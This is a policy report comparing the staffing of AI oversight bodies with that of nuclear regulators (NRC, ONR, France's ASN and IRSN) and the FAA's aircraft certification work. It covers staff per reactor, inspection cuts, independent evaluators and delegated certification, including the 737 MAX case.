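Britain offers some evidence that a central service can provide this help. In a speech on 12 October, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said a central monitoring service had helped government bodies fix weaknesses in their systems in eight days instead of 50. Officials had also used frontier AI at a series of internal events to find more than 400 software flaws in public sector systems. The figures are the government's own and concern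 computer security, where flaws are fairly easy to confirm. Advice on whether an AI product is safe would be harder to share this way.

Coordination takes up staff time too. Suppose ten agencies each have one AI official, and every pair of officials talks for an hour a week. Each official then spends nine hours a week in these conversations, almost a quarter of a 40-hour week. If one official acts as coordinator and the others talk only to that person, the coordinator still spends nine hours, but everyone else spends only one. The total across the ten agencies falls from 90 hours of staff time a week to 18.

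AI oversight spread across several agencies needs a coordinator. In the United States, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the President on science across the government. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a July hearing, puts the office's budget at about $8 million and its staff at an estimated 33 full-time equivalents in 2026, to cover every field of science. The office could hardly coordinate AI oversight across a dozen agencies without more staff.

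In May 2026 the blogger thezvi wrote in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the Commerce Department was deciding who could use the most powerful AI model while fighting the intelligence agencies over who should control such decisions. This is one commentator's account, but a dispute like this could leave a company waiting weeks for an answer or getting two different ones, even if both sides have capable staff.

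Britain could have a similar problem with AI agents. In his October speech, Narayan said that the culture department, which has a cyber minister, would work with the NCSC and UK AISI on ways to contain agents that go out of control. The Budget later that month added the National Agentic Security Unit. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers, these four bodies would each have some claim to deal with it. Unless the government decides in advance which one takes charge, each could lose time waiting for another to act.

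Putting all the experts in one agency is also risky, because one bad appointment or budget decision can disrupt all their work. CAISSI went through several leaders in 2026, and testers at another agency could have carried on while it looked for a new one. Spreading staff across agencies offers less protection against losing access to the models. When the Trump administration blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States, a second British testing team would have been shut out as well. Narayan later announced that UK AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

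## Nuclear power: staff and inspectors per reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does nearly all the regulation of civilian nuclear power in the United States. It writes the safety rules, licenses reactors and the people who operate them, inspects the plants and runs a research programme with help from outside laboratories. For fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, it had a budget of $971.5 million and funding for 2,802 full-time-equivalent staff, according to the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. That is about 97 times CAISI's budget. The NRC oversees 95 operating power reactors at about 55 sites.

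Fees from regulated companies cover about $819 million of the regulator's budget, or roughly five-sixths, and taxpayers pay the remaining $153 million. The full budget comes to $10.2 million per reactor.

### Staff per reactor

Dividing all 2,802 staff by 95 reactors gives 29.5 per reactor. Counting only the 1,698 who work on reactor safety gives 17.9, and narrower counts give even lower ratios.

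| Staff counted, fiscal year 2026 | FTE | Per reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | 2,802 | 29.5 |
| Reactor safety, including new designs | 1,698 | 17.9 |
| Operating reactors only | 1,380 | 14.5 |
| Oversight of operating reactors | 485 | 5.1 |

Most of the difference between 29.5 and 17.9 comes from two groups. About 460 staff deal with nuclear materials and waste, including fuel factories, used fuel and radioactive sources in hospitals. Another 574 work in corporate support, which includes computing and finance. Most of the materials staff don't belong in a count of reactor regulators, but reactor engineers depend on corporate support. The NRC assigns 451 of the support posts to reactor safety, and including them raises the ratio from 17.9 to 22.6. This is the fairest figure to compare with UK AISI's total of 250, which also includes operations staff.

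These figures all count posts that Congress funded, and the NRC employs fewer people than that. Its headcount fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to official figures quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece that defends the agency's recent changes. The June 2026 headcount works out to about 26 staff per reactor, or about 16 in reactor safety if that programme lost staff at the same rate as the rest of the agency.

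For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked Congress to give the NRC $892.3 million and 2,606 full-time equivalents, a 7% cut in posts. To fill all of those posts, the NRC would still have to replace everyone who left and hire about 130 people on top of its June headcount.

### What one reactor gets

The NRC normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each site. They work there full time, watching tests, checking equipment and following up faults the company has recorded. Specialists from the regional offices visit to inspect areas such as fire protection and security. The NRC limits how long a posting lasts because an inspector who spends many years at one plant may grow too sympathetic to its staff. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) has investigated inconsistent guidance on these postings and on inspectors' objectivity.

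The NRC carries out a minimum set of inspections at every plant each year, called the baseline programme, and inspects plants that perform badly more often. The programme is part of the Reactor Oversight Process, introduced in 2000, which also uses performance data reported by the companies. According to an NRC commissioner's voting paper, the baseline was 2,165 hours per site per year in 2000 and about 2,000 hours before a round of cuts in 2026. With 95 reactors at 55 sites, 2,000 hours per site is about 1,160 hours per reactor.

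An NRC employee has about 1,481 hours a year for direct work after leave, training and administration, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), so the baseline inspection of an average reactor takes about 0.8 of a full-time employee's year. The agency has almost 30 staff per reactor. Baseline hours exclude preparation, travel, report-writing and the time resident inspectors spend on unexpected events, so the total effort is larger. The 2027 budget request assigns 280 staff to reactor inspection and related checks, or about three per reactor.

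In 2026 the NRC charges $337 an hour for inspections and licence reviews. About $154 of this pays the staff who do the work, $49 pays for support within their programmes, and $133 covers agency-wide costs. The rate rose from $318 the year before, mainly because many staff had left, leaving fewer working hours over which to spread the agency's support costs.

The commissioners approved changes in March 2026. Together with others from 2025 and some proposed for security, these would cut baseline hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The table below applies that cut to the 2,000 hours.

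| Baseline inspection | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per site per year | 2,000 | 1,240 |
| Hours per reactor per year | 1,160 | 720 |
| Full-time staff per reactor | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost per reactor at $337 an hour | $390,000 | $240,000 |

For 2026, the owner of a US power reactor pays the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) an annual fee of $5.88 million per reactor, plus hourly charges. To set most of the annual fee, the NRC subtracts the hourly charges it expects to collect from the cost of regulating power reactors, makes a few small adjustments and divides the remainder equally among the 95 reactors, whatever their size. The remainder was $527.6 million, or $5.55 million per reactor. The rest of the fee covers used fuel storage and decommissioning. The NRC expects hourly charges to the whole power reactor group to total $158.6 million, an average of $1.67 million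 per reactor, though companies with new designs pay some of that.

The owner of an average reactor therefore pays about $7.5 million a year in NRC fees. Even before the cuts, only about 5% of that paid for baseline inspection hours. The rest pays for licence changes, research, rule-writing, emergency response and overheads. Two reactors' annual fees would more than cover the cost of running CAISSI for a year.

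Licensing takes more staff per case than routine inspection. In 2027 the NRC expects to use 49 staff to review seven applications to build advanced reactors, or seven staff each, and 43 staff to review 11 licence renewals, or about four each. It also expected operators of existing plants to make 562 requests for licence amendments and exemptions in 2026, almost six per reactor.

### Three Mile Island and the resident inspectors

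The NRC authorised the resident inspector programme in 1977 and was still placing people at plants when the worst accident in US commercial nuclear power happened. Early on 28 March 1979, a valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from one of the two reactors. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, and later studies found no clear health effects on people nearby. The first NRC team arrived from its regional office about six hours after the accident began.

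Afterwards the NRC expanded the programme until at least two inspectors lived near each plant and worked only there. This gave the agency its own source of information at every site, so it no longer depended on what a company reported by telephone.

A resident inspector probably couldn't have prevented the accident, which began at four in the morning and did most of its damage within a few hours. A better chance to prevent it came 18 months earlier, in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and came to little harm. An NRC inspector, James Creswell, spent months pressing the agency to look into safety problems at Davis-Besse, but neither the NRC nor the manufacturer gave other plants a clear warning.

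The NRC therefore had an inspector who saw the danger, but no reliable way to turn one plant's mistake into instructions for the others. Analysts at headquarters do most of that work, and the annual fee pays for many of them. Counting only the inspectors at the sites would leave out the people best placed to keep other plants from repeating a mistake.

### The case that the agency is too large and slow

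Critics of the NRC argue that it delays reactors that would be safe and makes them so expensive that companies give up. Supporters of a recent rule to speed up licensing, including the Heritage Foundation and the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, called the traditional process slow and costly, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. Developers also complained that keeping licensing and inspection in separate parts of the agency made it harder to deal with problems early and keep to a schedule (POWER, *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify*, 2026).

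The agency's last expansion gives this argument some support, because it shows that hiring more reviewers doesn't guarantee a quick review. In 2007 the NRC expected at least 20 applications for 29 reactors, and by 2010 it had grown to about 4,000 staff. According to Freedom Bunker, licensing two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took nearly four years, and most of the other projects were never completed. Cheap natural gas was a major reason they failed, so the regulator was not solely responsible.

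Congress responded with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. The act led the NRC to adopt a mission statement about enabling nuclear power as well as protecting the public, and required it to make licensing and inspection more efficient. It also cut the hourly rate the NRC charges developers of advanced reactors to less than half the normal rate (the reduced rate is $154 in 2026), and gave the agency new powers to hire people directly, pay them more and award bonuses.

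President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12. Caps on fees, which took effect in August 2026, are meant to enforce the deadlines. Once a company's fees reach the cap, the NRC can't bill it for more hours, so a slow review costs the agency money.

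The NRC also announced in February 2026 that it would reorganise into three divisions, covering new reactors, operating reactors, and materials and waste. Each would have its own licensing and inspection staff. The NRC hoped to finish the reorganisation by the end of September.

The NRC also dropped five of the resident inspectors' 13 baseline procedures and moved the most important checks into other procedures, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Since 2025, inspectors have aimed for the minimum number of checks under each procedure instead of a number nearer the middle of the allowed range. A team inspection of plant engineering that took 175 hours every year will now happen every three years, an average of about 58 hours a year, according to NRC slides. By 2028, companies will lead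 the mock attacks that test their own guards, and NRC staff will observe (Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026)).

The NRC defends the cuts by saying that plants perform better than they did in 2000 and that the abandoned procedures rarely found problems. This is reasonable, but a procedure may find few problems because companies know an inspector will check. The NRC won't learn how much of the good record depended on companies expecting inspections until it has stopped checking for a while.

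### The staff losses and the case for depth

The NRC lost a net total of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026. Counts of departures vary because they cover different periods. The NRC lists 335 departures and 105 arrivals in fiscal year 2025, while the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit that promotes advanced reactors, counts more than 400 departures and 63 arrivals in calendar year 2025. Only the calendar-year count includes the 90 people who left under a federal resignation scheme in the last three months of 2025, after the fiscal year had ended.

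Staff totals don't show the loss of experience. Bradley Crowell, one of the NRC's five commissioners, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the agency was losing its "very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. He called this unsustainable. A 2025 NRC letter lists six senior resident inspectors from the southeastern region among the staff on leave before resigning. The agency's latest budget request includes resident inspectors among its critical needs.

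The Nuclear Innovation Alliance also calls the departures "highly concerning". Its members' interests make this more persuasive than the same complaint from an opponent of nuclear power, because developers need a regulator with enough experts to review their designs and a public that trusts the reviews.

The NRC has made little use of the ADVANCE Act's hiring powers. By July 2026 it had awarded $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people but hadn't used its powers to hire directly or offer higher pay. Officials told GAO they wanted to finish the reorganisation and a study of staffing needs first, and the planning tool for that study was late. However, new arrivals outnumbered departures again by spring 2026, according to Freedom Bunker.

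Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, argues that better methods can make up for a smaller staff, and officials think efficiencies could reduce the need for staff by about 300 posts. The best evidence so far is that the agency approved a permit to build the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, in 14 months, compared with an earlier estimate of 36. But this is one case, and the reactor still needs separate permission to operate because it is being licensed in two steps. GAO found it too soon to judge whether the new methods have made up for the lost staff, although most of the people it interviewed weren't worried about safety or delays.

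Defenders of a larger NRC make a claim about accidents, which is much harder to test than a claim about delays. If each reactor had a one in 100,000 chance of a serious accident each year, the country's 95 reactors would have one about every 1,050 years on average. If weaker oversight made accidents ten times more likely, the average would be one about every 105 years. Even then, the first decade would most likely pass without an accident, so a clean record wouldn't show that the cuts were safe.

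Inspection findings would normally give an earlier warning, but the commissioners also changed the test for which findings are serious enough to document, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). A fall in recorded findings after 2026 could mean that plants had improved, that inspectors had inspected less, or that they were recording fewer of the problems they found.

Having inspectors at the site doesn't guarantee safety either. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where a valve stuck in 1977, discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant during the several years the damage was growing. More hours of the same inspections might not have helped, but an inspector with the experience to recognise the warning signs, and managers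 willing to shut the plant early, probably would have. This suggests that the departure of senior staff is a bigger worry than the fall in total staff numbers.

Under a rule from October 2026, companies can reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense. The NRC promises to review each application independently. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, fear that some of the data will be classified and that military reactors work to different safety standards. Reusing good data saves time at little risk, but independent review requires staff who know enough to spot bad data, which depends on keeping experienced people.

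### Britain's ratio

Staff per reactor varies greatly between countries. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) employs roughly 700 people, and the country has nine operating power reactors at five sites. That is about 78 staff per reactor, more than two and a half times the NRC's 29.5.

British reactors don't necessarily get closer attention, because ONR also regulates Sellafield, a huge nuclear waste and used fuel site, as well as closed power stations, nuclear weapons and submarine factories, and the construction of new reactors. It would need only about 130 people working on operating reactors, less than a fifth of its staff, to match the American figure of 14.5 per reactor. Fixed work, such as writing rules or keeping an emergency centre ready, also raises the ratio in a country with few reactors, even if its regulator is no more thorough.

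### Why reactors are easy to count

Staff per reactor is a useful measure because reactors are few, fixed in place and licensed one by one. The NRC can plan years ahead to have two inspectors at each site, and no company can legally run a reactor the agency hasn't counted. The number changes so slowly that a single addition is noticeable. When the Palisades plant in Michigan returned to the list, 95 reactors shared the annual fees instead of 94, which saved each of the others about $59,000 a year.

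The reactors are also alike. All large American power reactors use ordinary water for cooling and belong to two basic types, so an inspector can move between plants without learning the technology from scratch, and a fault at one plant is a useful warning to many others. This is starting to change, because several designs now under review use other coolants or are much smaller. If companies build many of them, an average across all reactors will be a poorer guide to how closely the NRC watches any one reactor.

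## Technical support organisations, national laboratories and outside evaluators

The NRC employs many of the engineers who check reactor safety, so its staff total is a reasonable guide to its capacity. In some other countries, most such engineers work for a separate organisation, so a count of the regulator's staff leaves them out.

### How a regulator gets expert advice

A technical support organisation is an expert body that analyses safety questions for a regulator but doesn't make the regulator's decisions. According to *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions* (2018), by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, some are departments of the regulator, as in the United States, Canada and Japan, and others are separate bodies, as in Germany and South Korea. Individual consultants don't qualify, because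 a support organisation has to maintain its expertise over the long term.

If a power company asks to run a reactor at a higher output, it submits its own safety analysis, which the regulator sends to the experts with a list of questions. The experts make a preliminary assessment of the risks, choose their methods and run their own calculations, for example of how hot the fuel would get if a cooling pipe broke. Colleagues check the results independently. The experts then report the company's position, their own conclusions and any recommendations. The regulator makes the decision and stays responsible for it even if the advice was wrong. The IAEA adds that the experts' work can never make up for a poor analysis by the company, which has the main duty to show that its plant is safe.

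A country may have few specialists in a subject, and the industry wants to hire them too. When a support organisation works for both the regulator and a company, the IAEA recommends that it use different analyses, people, equipment and software for each job. The IAEA concedes that in many fields both jobs use the same software because reliable alternatives are scarce. A support organisation can also be a private business. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, has bought advice from a division of Amec Foster Wheeler, an engineering company.

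Support organisations also do research, which keeps their experts up to date and trains new ones. In 2015 the French support organisation spent 41% of its budget on research and the German one spent 54%, so only some of their staff were answering regulators' questions at any one time.

### France with and without its experts

Until 2025, France's nuclear safety authority, ASN, inspected plants and made decisions, while a separate institute, IRSN, gave it expert advice. IRSN also did research and advised several ministries.

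At the end of 2024 ASN employed 541 people, 332 of them inspectors. IRSN had 1,789 staff and devoted the equivalent of 422 full-time staff to supporting ASN, according to ASN's annual report. The table adds these staff and their budgets in stages. The ratios use France's 57 power reactors.

| Staff counted, 2024 | Staff | Per reactor | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASN alone | 541 | 9.5 | €75 million |
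| ASN and IRSN's work for it | 963 | 16.9 | €164 million |
| ASN and all of IRSN | 2,330 | 40.9 | €382 million |

ASN alone has about a third as many staff per reactor as the NRC, which has 29.5. Adding all of IRSN's staff brings the French figure to almost 40% above the NRC's. The NRC's total includes its own researchers, so the fairest French figure is between 17 and 41 staff per reactor. The middle row is slightly imprecise because it adds a headcount to full-time equivalents, and because ASN's 541 staff included some people on loan from IRSN.

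ASN received the advice free of charge. According to ASN, IRSN spent €88.4 million on supporting it in 2024, of which the state provided €45.1 million and a levy on nuclear operators €41.3 million. The remaining €2 million probably came from IRSN's reserves. EDF, which runs all of France's power reactors, paid more than three-quarters of the operators' total contribution to IRSN. Parliament had made the levy compulsory, so EDF couldn't withhold the money if it disliked the advice.

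On 1 January 2025 most of IRSN merged with ASN to form a new authority, ASNR, while IRSN's defence experts moved to the armed forces ministry. About 1,600 people came from IRSN and 500 from ASN, according to a hearing at the French National Assembly. ASNR's first budget was €380 million (ASNR, 2025), five times ASN's budget the year before. Almost all of that apparent growth came from combining two existing organisations.

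### The argument over the merger

The government proposed the merger in February 2023. According to NEI Magazine, it argued that a single body would be more independent, pool scarce skills and speed up reviews. A report from the Assemblée nationale also concluded that the two bodies could share information more easily on the most technical cases, and that ASN could have more say in how the state funded the expertise it used.

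Parliament rejected the plan that spring. Jean-François Rapin, a senator who examined IRSN's finances, found broad agreement that it did good work and that the system functioned well. The evidence for the merger therefore concerned speed more than safety failures. In *Relance du nucléaire* (Rapin, 2023), he was more worried about IRSN's income, which had fallen from €301 million in 2012 to €271 million in 2022. Most of the cuts had fallen on research.

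Trade unions objected that the government was removing a safeguard. The CGT, a large union federation, argued in a paper on the merger that decision-makers should not control the people who assess risks. A manager who wants to approve a reactor on time could press experts in the same organisation to soften their conclusions. IRSN also published the opinions that ASN requested, so outsiders could see when ASN departed from its experts' advice. Lorino, an academic who has studied the reform, questions what will become of this openness.

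ASN's leaders disagreed. They told Rapin that IRSN was a contractor carrying out work that ASN had ordered, not a counterweight to the authority. If they were right, bringing IRSN in-house did little harm. But IRSN had its own management, and ASN didn't control its budget, so IRSN could give ASN unwelcome advice without risking its income. That independence had some value, though the American, Canadian and Japanese regulators also keep their experts in-house, and the IAEA accepts both models.

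The unions also objected to the timing. Sgen-CFDT's *Motion CNESER* (2023) said the reorganisation would come just as the workload peaked, because ASN and IRSN had received most of the applications for France's planned new facilities in 2023. The government still revived the plan that July, and Parliament passed it in May 2024. The merger didn't shrink the inspectorate much in its first months, as the merged body, ASNR, had 325 inspectors in mid-2025.

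### Germany's institute and America's laboratories

Germany's support organisation, GRS, is a non-profit company with public and private funding. In 2015 it had 350 staff and a budget of €60 million, according to the IAEA. Germany shut its last power reactors in 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to GRS's current work, but they show the scale of technical support that a country with a medium-sized nuclear industry once funded.

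The NRC's equivalent is its research office, which had 205 staff and about €90 million in 2015. That is about €440,000 per employee, compared with roughly €170,000 at both IRSN and GRS. The most likely reason is that the NRC pays outsiders to do much of the work, including national laboratories owned by the Department of Energy. Sandia National Laboratories, for example, develops the software the NRC uses to simulate reactor core meltdowns.

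If the research office's own staff cost as much per person as those at IRSN and GRS, they would have taken about €35 million of the budget, leaving €55 million for outside work. At the same rate, that would pay for about 320 people. This is only an estimate, since American salaries are higher and some of the money goes on equipment. Even so, counting these outside experts would raise the NRC's staff by only around a tenth, while counting IRSN's staff more than quadruples ASN's.

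### Laboratories and scientific panels for AI

UK AISI and its American counterpart at NIST are more like support organisations than the NRC, because they analyse models but can't license or ban them. Support organisations are therefore a fairer comparison for staff numbers. UK AISI's 250 staff are a seventh of IRSN's last workforce and about 70% of GRS's in 2015, but less than a tenth of the NRC's 2,802. However, IRSN advised an authority that could shut a reactor. Britain has no regulator with similar power over frontier models, so a company can ignore UK AISI's findings.

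Both bodies also get outside help. In November 2024 the American centre set up a taskforce on national security risks that included ten of the Department of Energy's laboratories. Some laboratory scientists have clearance to work with nuclear weapons secrets, so they can judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct, which even a skilled tester without clearance can't do. The laboratories also have powerful computers. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists to expand the centre, says that running the computer at Oak Ridge costs $200 million to $300 million a year, or 20 to 30 times the centre's budget.

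The laboratories' help is hard to include in a comparison because their budgets pay for much besides AI testing. It is also less dependable than a support organisation's work. IRSN had a five-year agreement with ASN and an annual list of tasks, whereas a laboratory with urgent weapons work might put an AI test aside. Some laboratories also have research partnerships with AI companies, so the IAEA's rule about using different people for each job would apply to them too.

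UK AISI works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Their specialists know how an attacker would use a model, which is hard to learn from a benchmark. Their own organisations presumably pay them, so UK AISI's £60 million a year does not include their salaries.

The EU's scientific panel of 60 independent experts first met shortly before August 2026, according to Politis. It resembles ASN's advisory committees more than IRSN. ASN had seven specialist committees with 227 seats, and for most subjects the members discussed reports that IRSN, ASN's own departments or a working group had already written. If each of the EU's 60 experts gave ten days a year, the AI Office would gain 600 days of work a year, equivalent to fewer than three full-time staff. The panel could be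 very good at finding mistakes in an analysis, but the AI Office needs other people to do the analysis first.

### Private evaluators, and who pays and chooses them

Non-profits and companies also test frontier models. METR, a non-profit, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete on its own. Governments can use such results without paying for the tests, so private evaluators may add to public capacity even though public budgets don't include them.

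Outside experts' independence depends partly on who hires them. Suppose an evaluator earns a quarter of its income from each of four AI companies. If one company responds to a harsh report by hiring someone else, the evaluator loses that income. Even if it never hid a finding, it might learn to phrase criticism gently. France's levy on nuclear operators avoided this problem because the industry helped to pay for the experts but no operator could choose or dismiss them.

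The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. Auditors would therefore depend on the clearinghouse for future work, rather than on the companies they audit. The main weakness is that the fee is optional, so a company that expects a bad result could refuse to join. The clearinghouse would then lose that company's fee and one of the audits that matter most.

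Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so their proposal has private auditors do the testing. But the clearinghouse would itself be federal, so a president who could pressure an agency could probably pressure the clearinghouse too. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests having a non-profit run a fund for assessors instead. That would reduce political pressure, though the fund would have no power to make companies contribute.

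Illinois will require audits of developers covered by its law from 2028, but a legal duty to have an audit doesn't determine who selects the auditor. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies generally do for their accounts, the state will need staff who can recognise and reject a weak audit.

### Access, and the ability to judge advice

Independent auditors can usually access an AI model only through the same public interface as paying customers, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. This lets them show that the model will give dangerous instructions, but not check how the company trained it or whether staff ignored a warning. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further: under it, developers of models that could pose systemic risks should give external evaluators free access for testing (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates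 nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026).

Deeper access is expensive to provide safely. Some tests need a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that a testing centre could manage with 128 to 512 advanced chips, a small fraction of what a company uses for training, but would have to protect them against foreign governments. It puts the cost of setting up an expanded American centre at $155 million to $275 million. A small evaluator could hardly afford this, so testing inside the company's offices is often the practical choice.

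The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. These evaluators could see far more than an outsider with a customer account. Like the NRC's resident inspectors, they might also grow too sympathetic to the company after a few years. But resident inspectors are government employees who report to the government, while embedded evaluators add to public oversight capacity only if the company lets them tell the government what they find. The companies can also withdraw their pledges, which are voluntary.

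Even excellent outside work is of limited use to a regulator that can't understand it. The regulator's own staff have to ask the right question, notice when an answer rests on a doubtful assumption and decide what to do when two experts disagree. ASN had 541 staff to use the work of 422 full-time experts, or about five regulators for every four advisers. At that ratio the American centre, with perhaps 15 staff, could use the work of about 12 outside experts. The French ratio isn't a fixed rule, and a testing body needs fewer inspectors and lawyers than a nuclear regulator does. But if several hundred laboratory scientists sent reports to 15 people, most of the reports would probably go unchallenged.

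## Aviation: certification staff and the work delegated to manufacturers

In the United States, many of the people who check a new aircraft on the government's behalf work for the company that builds it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft, airlines and pilots, doesn't count them as staff. The FAA also runs the country's air traffic control, so its staff total includes tens of thousands of people who never check aircraft designs.

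### Who works at the FAA

The FAA has 44,846 full-time-equivalent staff for fiscal year 2026, according to its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*. Of these, 28,470 (63%) work in air traffic control, which has no equivalent at AI oversight bodies. They include almost 14,000 controllers and 5,800 technicians who maintain the equipment.

The FAA's safety organisation has 7,482 staff, a sixth of the agency's staff. It has two main parts. The Flight Standards Service oversees airlines, repair stations, pilots and mechanics. The Aircraft Certification Service approves the designs of aircraft and engines, and the factories that make them.

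The FAA had 4,086 safety inspectors and 728 safety engineers at the end of fiscal year 2025, according to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*. The engineers work in Aircraft Certification, but most of the inspectors deal with airlines and private flying. Only 251 non-supervisory inspectors cover manufacturing, and 57 of those cover the makers of large transport aircraft, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. The engineers and manufacturing inspectors together number about 980.

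The table compares these groups' budgets with CAISI's $10 million a year. The certification budget figure comes from a letter to Congress from the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), a trade body.

| Part of the FAA, fiscal year 2026 | Staff | Budget | Multiple of CAISSI's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | 44,846 | $22.6 billion | 2,260 |
| Safety organisation | 7,482 | $1.8 billion | 180 |
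| Aircraft Certification Service | About 980 engineers and factory inspectors (2025) | $379 million | 38 |

Using the whole agency would therefore exaggerate the gap about sixtyfold. It would also exaggerate the gap in staff. The FAA has about 180 times as many people as UK AISI, but its 980 engineers and factory inspectors are only about ten times as many as UK AISI's roughly 100 technical staff. The tenfold figure better reflects how many people can examine a new product. Flight Standards would belong in the comparison if governments also supervised the businesses that use AI, as the FAA supervises airlines.

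The FAA's technical workforce is shrinking. In fiscal year 2025 it hired 60 engineers and lost 91, a net fall of about 4%. It also hired 338 inspectors and lost 424. Replacing them is slow because the jobs require long experience. The average new recruit to the safety organisation is 46 years old, and the average employee is 54. Mitch Behm, the Transportation Department's deputy inspector general, told a House hearing in March 2026 that shortages made it hard to complete all the required inspections. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026) reports that the FAA sometimes inspects by video when an inspector would normally need to be on site.

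### How an aircraft gets its certificates

A manufacturer has to show that its design meets the rules, and the FAA has to confirm that it does. For a new airliner, this takes years.

1. The manufacturer applies, and the FAA settles the certification basis, which is the list of safety rules the design must meet. If the design has a feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it.
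2. The manufacturer writes certification plans. These set out how it will show compliance with each rule, for example by calculation, laboratory test or flight test, and who will judge the evidence.
3. The manufacturer runs the tests. Inspectors check that the parts and aircraft under test match the drawings, and FAA pilots fly some of the later test flights.
4. An FAA engineer, or a company employee acting for the FAA, reviews the evidence for each rule and makes a finding that the design complies.
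5. The FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design.
6. The FAA issues a production certificate once the manufacturer has shown that its factory can reliably build copies of the approved design. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

The first step can delay a new technology for years. The FAA has been evaluating applications for electric propulsion since 2018 but hadn't certified any crewed electric aircraft by May 2026, according to AIN (2026). Of 23 projects, only the air taxis from Joby Aviation and Archer Aviation had settled special airworthiness criteria. GAO found that two certification branches needed eight more people with electric propulsion experience in July 2025, though FAA officials said this wasn't slowing the work. If they are right, the delay comes more from writing rules for an unfamiliar kind of aircraft than from a shortage of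 engineers.

A manufacturer that changes an existing aircraft can apply for an amended type certificate instead of a new one. Parts that haven't changed can often stay under older rules. This saves a lot of work, but it can also make a large change look like a series of small ones.

### Company employees who act for the agency

The FAA has relied for decades on private individuals it calls designees, and had 8,452 of them at the end of 2025. About 2,320 work in aerospace medicine, many of them doctors who examine pilots. Another 1,889 work on aircraft certification, more than twice the number of FAA engineers.

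Large manufacturers have a broader arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA authorises the company as a whole, and the company sets up a unit of its own employees who make findings, inspect parts or issue certificates for the agency. Boeing, for example, pays its unit members and can promote them, but they are supposed to judge evidence as an FAA engineer would when they do delegated work. The FAA decides which findings to delegate, makes the rest itself and audits the unit. In aircraft certification, 63 organisations hold this authorisation.

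Before ODA, the FAA appointed individual company engineers to do checks, and they dealt directly with FAA engineers. Under ODA, Boeing chose the members of its unit and they reported to Boeing managers, so FAA engineers had less contact with the people doing the checks.

### The 737 MAX

The FAA approved the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 with an amended type certificate. That model was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), and the original dates from the 1960s. In October 2018 a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 (JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020)).

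In both crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. The software relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings on both flights.

At the time, about 1,500 Boeing employees did work delegated by the FAA, and the FAA office that oversaw them had just over 40 staff, or roughly one for every 35 Boeing employees. If those employees spent half their time on delegated work, they added the equivalent of 750 full-time staff, slightly more than the total number of engineers the FAA has today.

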